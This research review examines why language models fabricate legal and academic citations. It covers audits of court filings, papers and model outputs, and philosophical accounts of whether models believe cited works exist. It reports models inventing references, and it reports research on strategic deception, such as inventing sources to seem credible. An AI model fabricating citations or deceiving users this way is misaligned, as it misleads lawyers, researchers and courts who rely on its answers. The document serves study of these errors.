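# Fabricated Legal and Academic Citations by Language Models: Do the Models Believe the Works Exist?

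## What a fabricated citation is and how a model writes one

A fabricated citation is a reference to a court case, paper or book that does not exist. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes write one when a user asks for sources. In early 2023 ChatGPT gave a New York lawyer a citation to an appeals court decision called *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. Judge Castel found in *Mata v. Avianca* that no court had issued that decision. When asked for recent papers on a marketing technique, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 cited a 2010 article called "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making". *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) reports that this article does not exist either.

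A speaker who cites a nonexistent case may be mistaken, may be lying, or may not care whether the case is real, and the citation reads the same regardless. Knowing how a model produces references helps us judge whether it believed these works existed.

### From tokens to a reference

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. A selection procedure picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The model writes references the same way it writes other text, and unless the system has a search tool, it can't look anything up as it writes.

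The probabilities come from training on very large amounts of text, which, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, has no labels marking statements as true or false. The model is trained only on examples of fluent language. Spelling and brackets follow consistent patterns, and errors in them disappear as models grow. A pet's birthday follows no pattern, so a model can give it reliably only if it has memorised it. A reference contains both kinds of information. The order of the fields and the format of page ranges recur in millions of bibliographies, but who wrote a particular article and which volume it appeared in are arbitrary facts that the training text may contain only a handful of times.

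For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the research paper behind OpenAI's post, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT gave a title about boosting and online algorithms, DeepSeek gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", and Llama gave "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games". All three are plausible titles for a thesis in Kalai's field, but none of the answers has the right title or year. The paper also gives a lower bound on errors for arbitrary facts of this kind. For a model that has only been trained to predict text, the share of these facts it gets wrong should be at least the share that appears exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound assumes that the model's probabilities roughly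 match the frequencies in its training text.

Niimi looked for the same effect in references, using a paper's citation count to estimate how often the training text mentions it. Of 100 computer science references from GPT-4.1, 15 were entirely correct, 68 were for real papers but had some details wrong, and 17 matched nothing. Among the real papers, accuracy rose with the logarithm of the citation count (a correlation of 0.75). Niimi puts the turning point at about 90 citations and near-verbatim recall at about 1,200. These thresholds are rough because they come from only 100 references by one model, but the rise in accuracy with citation count is consistent with the statistical argument.

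A model that has started a reference keeps going even when it has no paper to cite, because ordinary text almost never interrupts a reference with a remark that no such article exists. After "Chitturi, P., Raghunathan, B.,", for example, the text usually continues with another name or a year. So even if no particular continuation is likely, some continuation in the shape of a reference is nearly certain. Each invented detail then becomes part of the text that the next token has to fit, a process that *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) describes as drift.

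Kalai and colleagues caution against putting too much weight on the fact that models write one word at a time, since human speakers do too. They attribute the errors to fitting a model to the distribution of language, whatever order it writes in. Having already begun a reference explains why a model carries on, but not why it started one it could not complete correctly.

Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) show in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* that models can easily produce references in the requested form, even when few of them can be confirmed. They put 144 questions to four models without search access and checked the references against two scholarly databases. When they required publication dates within a recent window, at most 2.6% of references fell outside it, but the share of GPT-4o's references that could be confirmed in the databases fell from 23.5% to 1.9%.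 Under three constraints at once, GPT-4o still produced 7.4 of the 8 references requested per question, but only 0.5% of them could be confirmed.

### One reference, field by field

GPT-4.1's marketing reference shows where the parts of a fabricated citation come from. RFM, a way of ranking customers by their past purchases, stands for recency, frequency and monetary value.

The author field lists Chitturi, Raghunathan, Sciandra and Sikora. Niimi traced the first two names to a real study. Models fail most often on author lists. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) checked 108,000 references from nine open-weight models, all much smaller than the leading systems of 2026. When a prompt asked for 15 references, no model got the authors right more than 14% of the time, while accuracy on titles ranged from 11% to 40%. Citation style made no measurable difference.

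When a model has no remembered name to put in a citation, it sometimes uses that of a well-known researcher. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, studied references in scientific papers that match no known work. Authors named in these references were 22% less likely than usual to correspond to any real researcher, but those who did had published 69% more than authors named in comparable real citations. For example, a 2025 journal article cited a piece that Ivan Oransky never wrote. Oransky co-founded Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn papers, which reported the case in *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* (2025).

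Models also strongly favor certain names when they invent people. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked models to make up experts, and one version of Claude Sonnet used the name Elena Vasquez in 66% of its answers. Those prompts asked for fiction, so the result only suggests that models favor the same names in fabricated citations.

The title begins with "RFM and CLV:", which comes from a real publication, but Niimi could not trace the rest to any source. The cited venue, the *Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice*, is real and suits the topic. Pairing a respectable venue with a title it never published is common, and Zhao, Tang and Qian call it "venue laundering".

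The year, 2010, is odd for a request about recent papers. The evidence conflicts on how well models reproduce years. Chen and colleagues found years correct about as often as titles, while Niimi found that models essentially failed to learn them, even for highly cited papers. Preprints and published versions often carry different years, which may explain some of the disagreement.

The numbers come last (volume 12, issue 1, pages 1 to 10), and all of them are fictitious. Many references also carry a DOI, a registered identifier whose prefix shows who registered it. Thousands of papers share a prefix, but the rest of the string belongs to one paper. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) describes fabricated references whose DOIs have the right prefix for the venue but don't belong to the cited work. In Chen and colleagues' test, accuracy on DOIs ranged from 6% in one model to 54%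 in another, so some models do memorise many of these strings.

### Four ways for a citation to be wrong

People use "hallucinated citation" for several different errors, and they bear differently on belief.

- A work can be wholly invented. Ansari classified 100 fabricated citations that the detection company GPTZero had found in papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2025, and counted 66 as total fabrications. One credited "John Smith and Jane Doe" with an article on avatars in virtual environments.
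- A reference can be a mixture of real works. The marketing article is one, and so are the spliced titles that Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, call "title mashups".
- A real work can appear with wrong details. GPT-4.1 gave Niimi the correct title and first author of the machine learning paper "Mega", then added invented co-authors, a wrong venue and wrong page numbers.
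- A misgrounded citation names a real work and cites it for something it does not say. The text of *Varghese* relied on *In re Rimstat*, a genuine decision about attorney misconduct, for a point about bankruptcy.

In this report, fabricated citations are invented works and mixtures, because only these raise the question of whether the model believed that something unreal existed. "Mega" is a real work, so if GPT-4.1 had any belief that it existed, that belief was true, and the error was in recalling the details. A misgrounded citation raises the question of what the model believed the work contained.

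It isn't always clear whether a faulty citation refers to a real work. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo, 2026) distinguishes a rephrased title, where a similar paper by the listed authors sits at the cited location, from a "fully mysterious" citation, where nothing similar can be found anywhere. A rephrased title may well be a misremembered real paper. Ansari's category of partial corruption, with 27 cases, includes both real titles with false authors and real authors credited with works that don't exist. Published counts of "fake citations" therefore can't be read directly as counts of cases where the model's belief that a work exists is in question.

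Some fabricated citations are inherited from earlier text. One of the nonexistent papers in Ansari's set had already appeared in the reference list of an early version of another paper, and Ansari suspects that a model learned it from text of that kind. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, discusses a nonexistent paper with 43 citations in Google Scholar and notes that such references predate language models. A model that repeats a reference that appeared many times in its training data is much like a student who copies a footnote. Such repetition is naturally read as an ordinary mistake, unlike the invention of a title that no one had ever written down.

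### Terms the evidence depends on

Sampling means choosing a token using the model's probabilities, and temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. At temperature 0 the system always takes the most likely token, while at temperature 1 it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Zhao, Tang and Qian ran their test at 0, so the fabricated references they collected were made of the models' top choices rather than unlucky draws.

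A base model has been trained only to predict text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, using example answers and rewards for preferred behaviour. Chen and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of one Qwen model and found similar accuracy in every field, so post-training did not introduce the errors, at least in that model.

In closed-book answering, the model uses only what it learned in training. With retrieval, the system first fetches documents for the model to work from. Academic search tools that copy citation details from a fixed collection almost never produce a nonexistent reference, as Tay explains, though the model can still misdescribe a real one. The question of whether the model believes a cited work exists arises most clearly in the closed-book case, because a faulty database can't explain the error.

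Newer models also invent fewer citations. Bienz and colleagues tried repeatedly to make ChatGPT 5 produce a fully fabricated citation and failed, although the model kept giving wrong authors and invalid DOIs. Much of the experimental evidence comes from older or smaller systems.

A probe is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train to detect some property from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. If a probe can separate real titles from invented ones, the activations contain information about the difference.

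AUC, the area under the curve, is a common measure of how well probes and other detectors work. It is the chance that the detector ranks a random positive case, such as an invented title, above a random negative case, such as a real title. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect sorting gives 1.

### Why citations suit the question

For most false statements, it is hard to tell whether a model made the claim up or repeated an error from its training data. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of the claim that people use 10% of their brains, which is false but widely repeated, so a model may simply have absorbed it. They call such a statement grounded, meaning that it has a basis in the training data, whether or not it is correct. For article titles, being grounded and being correct are nearly the same. Publishers want people to find real papers, so real titles appear all over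 the web and probably in the training data, whereas an invented title usually has no source there. Agrawal and colleagues therefore propose references as a "model organism" for research on fabrication, in the way that biologists use fruit flies.

Whether a cited work exists is also easy to check. Zhao, Wang and colleagues write that "a cited reference exists or it does not". Agrawal and colleagues searched the web for each title in quotation marks and counted it as invented if the search returned no results. On a sample of 100 titles, this crude rule matched the judgment of each of four human experts at least 99 times.

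Larger checks need more steps. Zhao, Wang and colleagues first looked for each title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large catalogues of research, and matched 95.1% of references. They then removed non-academic sources, repaired badly extracted titles, and searched for the rest in Google Scholar. This last step accepts a title if several papers cite it, so a fabricated title that several papers had copied would pass as real.

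Zhao, Tang and Qian instead gave each candidate match a score, s = 0.60t + 0.20a + 0.15y + 0.05v, where t is title similarity, a is the overlap in authors' surnames, y is agreement on the year, and v is venue similarity. They counted a reference as real if it scored 0.85 or above, fabricated if it scored below 0.60, and unresolved if it scored in between. Many references were unresolved. When they checked 35 of these by hand, 16 were fabricated, 4 were real, and 15 stayed unresolved.

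Whether a cited work exists is a yes-or-no question, but the methods for checking are imperfect, and when the citation comes from a published paper, it can be hard to tell whether a model made the mistake. Roughly one in four references in medical journal articles contains some error, according to the systematic reviews mentioned in *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, a report from CIDRAP, a University of Minnesota research centre. An author working from memory, or a reference manager with a faulty entry, can produce some of the same recombinations as a model. Researchers can avoid this problem by taking references straight from a model. If they work from published papers, they need a baseline from the years before chatbots. Zhao, Wang and colleagues use such a baseline and attribute to language models only the excess of unmatched references over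 the earlier rate.

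## How often it happens: audits of court filings, papers and models

Researchers have counted fabricated citations in court decisions, in published papers, and in references they requested from models. The rates range from about one reference in 700 to more than nine in ten. Much of that spread comes from differences in what they counted.

### Court filings

Damien Charlotin, a lawyer who teaches at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods. It held 116 cases on 25 May 2025 (Willison, 2025) and about 712 by late December, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The database's page, *AI Hallucination Cases*, listed 1,455 on 17 May 2026. Vaquill, a legal data company, found 2,184 in an update dated 10 October, and Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*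 (2026) reported 2,334 on 23 November.

Charlotin's database includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. An allegation is normally not enough, though Charlotin makes some exceptions. The database therefore omits fake citations that judges missed or didn't write about. It also covers material other than nonexistent cases. The entry for *Mata v. Avianca* lists ten fabricated decisions, seven misrepresented ones and a false quotation. Another entry concerns a Brazilian lawyer who filed a fable co-written with ChatGPT.

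Most of the people caught in the United States had no lawyer. In October 2026, Vaquill counted 1,492 American entries, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. A year earlier, Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, looked up the firms in 114 cases involving lawyers and found that 90% were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers.

New cases seem to have peaked. Robert reports 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. More careful checking by lawyers would also lower the count, and the latest figures may grow as Charlotin finds more decisions. Nobody knows how many filings involve AI, so these counts can't be converted to a rate.

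Court records also contain little information about the systems that wrote the citations. Vaquill found that 466 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers listed the AI tool only as "Implied" or "Unidentified". To establish that a case doesn't exist, a judge doesn't need to know which model cited it, what the lawyer asked, or whether the model had a search tool.

Legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering still hallucinate at rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The figures come from a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) lists this result among rates of fabricated citations and treats it as the most troubling, because the tools query a case-law database first. But Magesh and colleagues counted any answer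 that was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it, so the share of answers with an invented case could be much lower.

Academic search tools largely avoid inventing references by copying the details from a fixed collection, but Tay points out that a general-purpose model searching the open web can't easily do the same.

### Published papers

Zhao, Wang and colleagues audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint archives (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and PubMed Central, a collection of published biomedical articles. In all four, the share of references that matched no known work stayed roughly level until late 2022 and then rose, most steeply from mid-2024.

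By August 2025 the excess over the earlier level was 0.39% of references in arXiv, 0.21% in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% in SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and humanities. That comes to about 12,700 fabricated references a month. Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimate 146,932 for all of 2025, assuming the trend continued to December. They call this conservative because their matching accepts misspelled titles and ignores wrong authors.

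Attributing the excess to language models is a well-supported inference. Across arXiv's subfields, the rate of unmatched references rises with the estimated use of AI in writing (a correlation of 0.44), and the same pattern appears across individual papers. Most affected papers contain only a few such references. Zhao, Wang and colleagues suggest that models give authors a mix of real and fabricated references, and that authors accept some without checking.

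A smaller audit shows that such counts can be badly wrong. In January 2026, Kemal İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced. In November, İlter replaced that result. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* reports that 13 of 9,012 references (0.14%) were fabricated.

The first figure came mostly from faulty text extraction. İlter's software had read the references from PDF files, where extraction often drops the spaces between words. A valid DOI would run into the web address printed after it. Because the software set no limit on how many letters and slashes could follow, it looked up the whole string and, when the lookup failed, recorded the DOI as invented. Titles without spaces failed to match in a similar way, and the software also appears to have counted fragments of tables and captions as references to works that nobody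 could find.

For the second audit, İlter read the references from the authors' source files, treated a failed lookup as no evidence either way, and reviewed 326 doubtful entries individually. None of the 939 citations that the first audit had called phantoms was a fabrication, and automatic checking matched 652 of them to the cited work. The first audit had also extracted nothing from 16 of the 50 papers, which contained nine of the 13 real fabrications.

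One of the 13 was a reference to Self-Refine, a real paper on having models revise their own answers. The reference had the correct preprint identifier, but the authors were invented and the title had "with GPT-4" added to the end. Software that only checks whether an identifier exists would have passed it.

The audit by Zhao, Wang and colleagues is less prone to this kind of mistake. They also extracted some references from PDFs, but garbled references should have been about as common in 2021 as in 2025, so subtracting the earlier rate removes most of them from the estimate. İlter's first audit covered only a few months and had no earlier rate to subtract.

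İlter's corrected figure is lower than the 0.39% for arXiv, but the gap may not mean much. Eleven of the 13 fabrications came from two papers, so adding or removing one such paper would change the rate considerably. Both audits suggest that well under 1% of references in this kind of literature are fabricated.

### References straight from models

A reference is far more likely to be fabricated if it comes from a model without a search tool than if it comes from a published paper. This is unsurprising, because people still choose most published references and catch some of the fabricated ones.

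In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten mid-sized and small models for papers on 101 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. Naser told them to list at least eight papers and to "only cite papers you are confident exist". The share of citations that Naser could not confirm ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

A model that knew of only five papers had to break either the demand for eight or the instruction about confidence. These results therefore suggest that the models were often confident and wrong only if they followed that instruction about confidence. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano gave about half as many citations as the other models and had the two lowest rates. Naser suggests that their training may have taught them to cite only when confident.

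The rates also depend on how strictly Naser matched citations to real papers. Naser scored each match from 0 to 100 and counted anything below 80 as hallucinated. Lowering the threshold to 65 reduces the range to between 9.3% and 23.8%, and the rate for all ten models together from 42% to 17%. Most of the citations that change category are probably real papers with garbled details, so the model could have been right that the work existed. But the totals appear to include answers in which models picked papers from a list Naser supplied. If so, the rates for references recalled from memory would be higher.

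In Naser's tests, all ten models fabricated more when asked for recent advances than when asked for influential, older papers. Hallucination rates also differed by field, at 26.6% in AI and 50.1% in structural engineering. Naser attributes these differences to older, famous papers and AI research appearing more often in the training text, which fits Niimi's finding that models recall highly cited papers better. So models fabricate most where their training text covers the literature least, but these rates don't show whether they register when they lack that coverage.

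Naser also reports that no model cited anything "when unprompted", in 3,030 responses, and concludes that requests for citations cause the fabrication. The experiment can't support this conclusion, because in that condition the models were instructed not to cite specific papers, authors or references. The result shows only that they followed this instruction. Testing whether models fabricate citations without being asked for any would require asking ordinary questions that don't mention citations.

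Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They removed one reference from each of 69 passages from biomedical papers and asked 26 models to supply it without web search. They counted a reference as fabricated if its title matched nothing in four scholarly indexes. Real papers with wrong authors or identifiers went into other categories, so their count comes closer than Naser's to measuring how many cited works don't exist.

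Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% contained a fabricated reference. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%. The overall rate matches the 55% that Walters and Wilder found for GPT-3.5 in 2023, but models could still have improved since then. The 26 models include some very small ones, such as Ministral 3B, which fabricated 98.4% of the time. The task also gave models little freedom to choose papers they could cite correctly. And most of the test passages, 50 of 69, had already appeared in print with a fabricated reference.

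Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, at 10.2%, largely because it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. When it did answer, 21.3% of its responses were fabrications. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 14.9% of the time, and every other model declined in fewer than 3% of responses. Both Claude models stated that they could not supply reliable bibliographic information. Abstention may therefore indicate that a model has some measure of what it doesn't know. Never declining is weaker evidence that a model lacks such a measure, because it may have learned in training to always answer.

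The newest model in this test dates from May 2026, so the results don't describe the leading systems at the end of that year. They also don't show what happens when a model can search. *Sources of Truth* (2026) tested newer models with search tools on 380 questions about mental health. GPT-5.4-mini searched only 50.3% of the time, while Gemini 3.5 Flash appears to have searched 88.2% of the time. When GPT-5.4-mini didn't search, it still gave a full answer, but without linked citations. A fair comparison would therefore need to record which answers used search, not just which models had access to it.

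### Invented references and learned ones

A model can produce a nonexistent reference by inventing it or by repeating one from its training text, and the audits suggest that it usually invents it. Topaz and colleagues knew which false reference had been printed in 50 of their passages, so they could check whether models repeated it. The average similarity between titles was 0.34, where 1 means identical, and the identifiers almost never matched. Some of the printed fabrications may have been too recent or too obscure for the models to have learned, but the models were still inventing new references.

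Naser could match 16.5% of the titles given by only one model to real papers, compared with 95.6% of those given by three or more. This also suggests that models have not commonly learned the same false references from shared training text, since they would then agree on nonexistent papers more often.

A model could easily have learned the citation for at least one nonexistent paper. "The art of writing a scientific article", by Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton, supposedly appeared in the *Journal of Science Communications* in 2000. Neither the article nor the journal exists. The publisher Elsevier made up the reference as a formatting example for authors. Harzing (2017), in *The mystery of the phantom reference*, describes how the statistician Pieter Kroonenberg found it in a journal's author guidelines. By then it had almost 400 citations in Web of Science, a major citation index, according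 to Retraction Watch's *The "phantom reference"* (2017). A Rutgers blog reported 1,180 citations in Google Scholar in November 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released.

Harzing blames sloppy writing and poor quality control. More generally, copying helps false references spread. *GhostCite* (2026) cites an estimate that authors copy a substantial fraction of their citations from other papers without consulting the originals.

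That Google Scholar count is close to the roughly 1,200 citations at which Niimi found near-verbatim recall of real papers. If false references work the same way, a model could have memorised this one in full. Repeating it would then mean copying an error that appears in hundreds of bibliographies. If a model believes that a newly invented paper exists, the belief must come from somewhere else, such as how well the title fits the topic and the named authors.

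However, a false reference can keep turning up without models having learned it. In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, Ben Williamson (2026), who edits an academic journal, describes finding that an author had cited "Education governance and datafication", a 2021 article attributed to Williamson, who never wrote it. Other papers cite it too, sometimes with Nelli Piattoeva as co-author. Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* summarises a study of this case, which argues that such references are predictable combinations of real authors, journals, dates and keywords. If so, two models could invent the same reference independently. Authors may also have copied it from one another. The Elsevier reference is a clearer example of one a model could have learned, because it was widespread before chatbots.

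Models may increasingly repeat nonexistent references that they learned from their training data. Zhao, Wang and colleagues traced bioRxiv preprints to their journal versions and found that 85.3% of the unmatched references remained after publication. They also found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication but already appear in several reference lists. Future models will probably train on some of these papers. Experiments on belief will need to separate nonexistent references the model learned from those it invented, for example by searching for each title in text from before the model's training cutoff.

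### One rate, several explanations

Even a perfect count of invented references would not show whether the models believed the works existed. Topaz and colleagues found a fabrication rate of 35.3% for the 2026 models. A model could reach that rate while being certain that every work it cited existed, in which case its fabrications would be sincere errors. It could also have a credence of about 0.65 in each reference and state them all without qualification. Its credences would then be well calibrated, but it would be misreporting its uncertainty. Or it might represent each invented work as nonexistent and cite it anyway, or have no view about existence at all.

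The first of these models would treat real and invented references alike, while the third would have information that separates them almost perfectly. Detecting a difference between real and invented references requires comparing individual references from the same model, by questioning it about each one or by measuring its activations as it writes them.

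## What it would mean for an invented citation to be sincere

A sincere speaker believes what she says. A fabricated citation is therefore sincere only if the model believed the work existed when citing it. A model can fail this test by lying, but also in other ways.

### Truthfulness, honesty and the sincerity condition

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, define three properties by comparing a system's statements, its beliefs and the world. For any statement S:

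- A truthful system states S only if S is true.
- An honest system states S only if it believes S.
- An undeluded system believes S only if S is true.

A system is honest if it believes what it states, and undeluded if what it believes is true. A system that is both must also be truthful. So when a model cites a case that does not exist, either it did not believe the case existed or it believed this falsely. The citation is a sincere error if the model believed the case existed. Otherwise it is dishonest by this definition, even if the model has no beliefs at all.

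Evans and colleagues recommend holding AI systems to a standard of truthfulness rather than honesty, partly because it is unclear what beliefs, if any, a system like GPT-3 has. Judge Castel likewise did not need to know what ChatGPT believed to find that *Varghese* did not exist, but his finding leaves open whether ChatGPT was sincere.

Speech-act theory, the philosophical study of what people do by speaking, also connects assertion with belief. In John Searle's version, each kind of speech act has a sincerity condition. A sincere promise requires an intention to keep it, and a sincere assertion requires a belief that the statement is true. An insincere assertion is still an assertion, but it expresses a belief that the speaker doesn't hold. Searle also allowed the strength of the expressed belief to vary, so a conjecture expresses a weaker belief than a flat statement. An unhedged reference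 with a volume and page number expresses a strong belief that the work exists.

### Sincere error

The usual word for fabricated citations, "hallucination", suggests sincere error, though few writers defend that as a general explanation. The best argument for this explanation is that people misremember in much the same way. A scholar who merges two real papers into one may feel as sure of the result as of a genuine memory. A model also writes real and invented references by the same process, which need not mark the invented ones as different.

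The argument works best for false references that the model learned from its training text, such as Elsevier's formatting example, because a newly invented title has no support there. Agrawal and colleagues also found that models often recalled who wrote real works but gave inconsistent authors for invented ones, which suggests that models treat the two differently. This objection isn't decisive, because people often believe that a paper exists but forget who wrote it.

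A sincere false citation could still do harm, and it might not be an accident. Evans and colleagues point out that if training rewards both honesty and some useful falsehood, a system can satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood, which they call "strategic delusion".

### Lying

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence behind it. The model may lack the facts and write something plausible. It may have learned in training that agreeing with users earns approval. Or it may have an objective that the user's false belief would serve, such as keeping the user engaged. The model writes the same sentence in all three cases, but the paper calls only the last one strategic deception.

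A fabricated citation could serve such an objective, because an answer with sources looks more credible than one without. Shi and colleagues list inventing sources for credibility as a possible form of strategic deception. If a model has information that a work does not exist but cites it anyway to impress the reader, it seems right to call the citation a lie.

To call an output deceptive, Shi and colleagues require evidence that the system pursues an objective, that it represents misleading the reader as a way to advance that objective, and that it chose the output for that reason. A false citation on its own is evidence for very little of this. They treat the ordinary hallucinated citation as the standard example of the opposite case, a side effect of training that rewarded fluent text that looks like a citation.

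Evans and colleagues use "lie" in a broader sense that doesn't depend on belief: a false statement that some process strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no selection for truth. A fabricated citation could be a lie in this sense if training had favored references that please readers, whether or not the cited works exist. This may be a good definition for regulators, but applying it doesn't show whether the model believed what it wrote.

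### Indifference to the truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for speech made without concern for truth. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt says that a bullshitter may not intend to deceive us about the facts or about his own beliefs. But he misrepresents his "enterprise", because he seems to be trying to tell us how things are when he isn't.

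Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied this idea to ChatGPT in 2024. As Fisher (2024) explains, they count any utterance as bullshit if the speaker is indifferent to its truth. "Hard" bullshit also involves an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda, while "soft" bullshit does not. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, because either it has no intentions, and so no intention to tell the truth, or its design directs its intentions at producing convincing text, which is often true but need not be.

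Fabricated citations fit this description well. In Zhao, Tang and Qian's test, GPT-4o supplied about the same number of references whether or not it had real ones to give.

Fisher objects that indifference may itself be a state of mind, in which case a mindless machine can't be indifferent. Even if indifference only means lacking an attitude, bullshitting still requires a speaker who says something. Wind in the trees can make a "shhh" sound, but it isn't asking for quiet. Fisher therefore proposes a definition that doesn't refer to mental states: a model bullshits when it responds to a factual question with content it has not first assessed for truth.

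This makes a philosophical question partly empirical, because a system might or might not carry out such an assessment. Fisher asked ChatGPT about the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond. In October 2023 it described the fall, the laughing onlookers and Major's good-natured smile. In November it answered the same prompt by saying there was no record of the incident. Fisher took this as a sign that ChatGPT had started to check its outputs, and concluded that models can bullshit but don't have to. Two answers are weak evidence of checking, since a model could also learn to respond sceptically to odd anecdotes without checking anything.

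Other critics reject the comparison altogether. Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, argues that Hicks and colleagues' case has implausible implications and incoherent broader aims. For citations, a more direct objection is that models sometimes decline to supply one, as Claude Opus 4.8 did in Topaz and colleagues' test. If it declined mainly when it did not know the missing paper, something connected with the paper's existence was affecting what it wrote.

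### Playing a part

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that a chatbot has no beliefs or intentions in the literal sense, but can play characters who do. A chatbot's instructions usually describe a helpful and knowledgeable assistant. The model continues the conversation as such a character would, and a knowledgeable assistant asked for sources would give some. On this view, a fabricated citation is like a line an improvising actor makes up while playing a lawyer.

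They illustrate the improvisation with the game of twenty questions. A person thinks of an object and answers questions about it, but a chatbot without hidden notes makes up each answer to fit the previous ones. If the user gives up, is told the object and regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits every answer, which shows that it had not chosen one at the start.

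Shanahan and colleagues use the same approach to distinguish three kinds of falsehood. If a model is just making something up, regenerating its answer many times should produce very different answers. If it is playing an honest character but has wrong information in its weights, the answers should barely change. For example, a model trained before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup would keep naming France as champions. A model playing a deceiver may also be consistent within one context, but its story should change with what the listener knows. A dishonest car dealer, for instance, would lie about a car's age only to a buyer who doesn't know it.

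Variation among titles does not show that a model is making them up, because a model that knows a hundred suitable papers could cite a different real one each time. A better test is to fix one title and ask repeatedly for a detail, as Agrawal and colleagues did with authors. Even then, a model can give consistent answers without believing them. When Brzozowski and Chung asked Claude Sonnet to invent experts, it kept using the name Elena Vasquez without any false belief that she existed.

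A more general objection is that Shanahan and colleagues were writing about base models, and they say it is unclear how later fine-tuning affects their account. A base model can continue as a lawyer, a novelist or a crank. Post-training makes one character so persistent that its apparent beliefs may predict nearly everything the system does. If so, it matters less whether the beliefs belong to the model or to the character. The role-play account also leaves the original question partly open, because we can still ask whether the character is mistaken, lying or bluffing.

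### No belief at all

Some sceptics deny that models have any beliefs. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) quotes an earlier statement of this view by Shanahan, that a bare language model doesn't really know anything because all it does is "sequence prediction". If so, ChatGPT had no belief about whether *Varghese* existed.

Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what training optimises with how the trained system achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet people form true beliefs in many areas because such beliefs help them survive and reproduce. Keeping track of which papers exist would likewise help a model predict bibliographies.

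The reply shows only that models could have beliefs. The sceptic's better argument is the empirical one that researchers may look for something that works like a belief and not find it. Herrmann and Levinstein accept this possibility and say that it would then probably not be useful to describe models as having beliefs. To test this, researchers need to know what to look for.

### What could count as a model's belief

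One tradition in philosophy identifies beliefs with dispositions. Someone who believes that a case exists will say so when asked, rely on it in an argument and look for it in a law library. A model has some of these dispositions. It can answer "yes", summarise the judgment or enter the citation into a search tool. But its answers may depend on wording or on what users like to hear. Economists avoid this problem with people by offering bets, but Herrmann and Levinstein note that a model can't collect its winnings and may not care about them.

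A related approach, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, attributes whatever beliefs best predict a system's behaviour. For example, treating a model as believing that *Varghese* exists is useful if it predicts how the model will answer questions, use search and respond to correction. Evans and colleagues expect a good method to attribute beliefs that predict what a system does where it acts competently and that correspond naturally to the computations behind its behaviour.

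Herrmann and Levinstein put more weight on those computations. A model's behaviour gives us limited evidence, but we can read and alter its internal state in ways we can't with a person. They look for an internal representation of truth and propose four criteria for treating it as belief-like, each a matter of degree.

Accuracy means that the representation is mostly right where we expect the model to know the answer. For citations, it should mark famous papers as real and obvious inventions as unreal. Accuracy isn't sufficient, because a representation of another property that correlates with truth, such as how familiar a title sounds, could also separate famous papers from inventions.

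Coherence means that a model's confidence levels in related statements are compatible. If a model gives high confidence to "this case exists", it should give low confidence to "this case does not exist". Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes from an earlier study by Azaria and Mitchell, which had been trained on statements without negations. On common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when the statements included negations, so the probes had probably not found a representation of truth.

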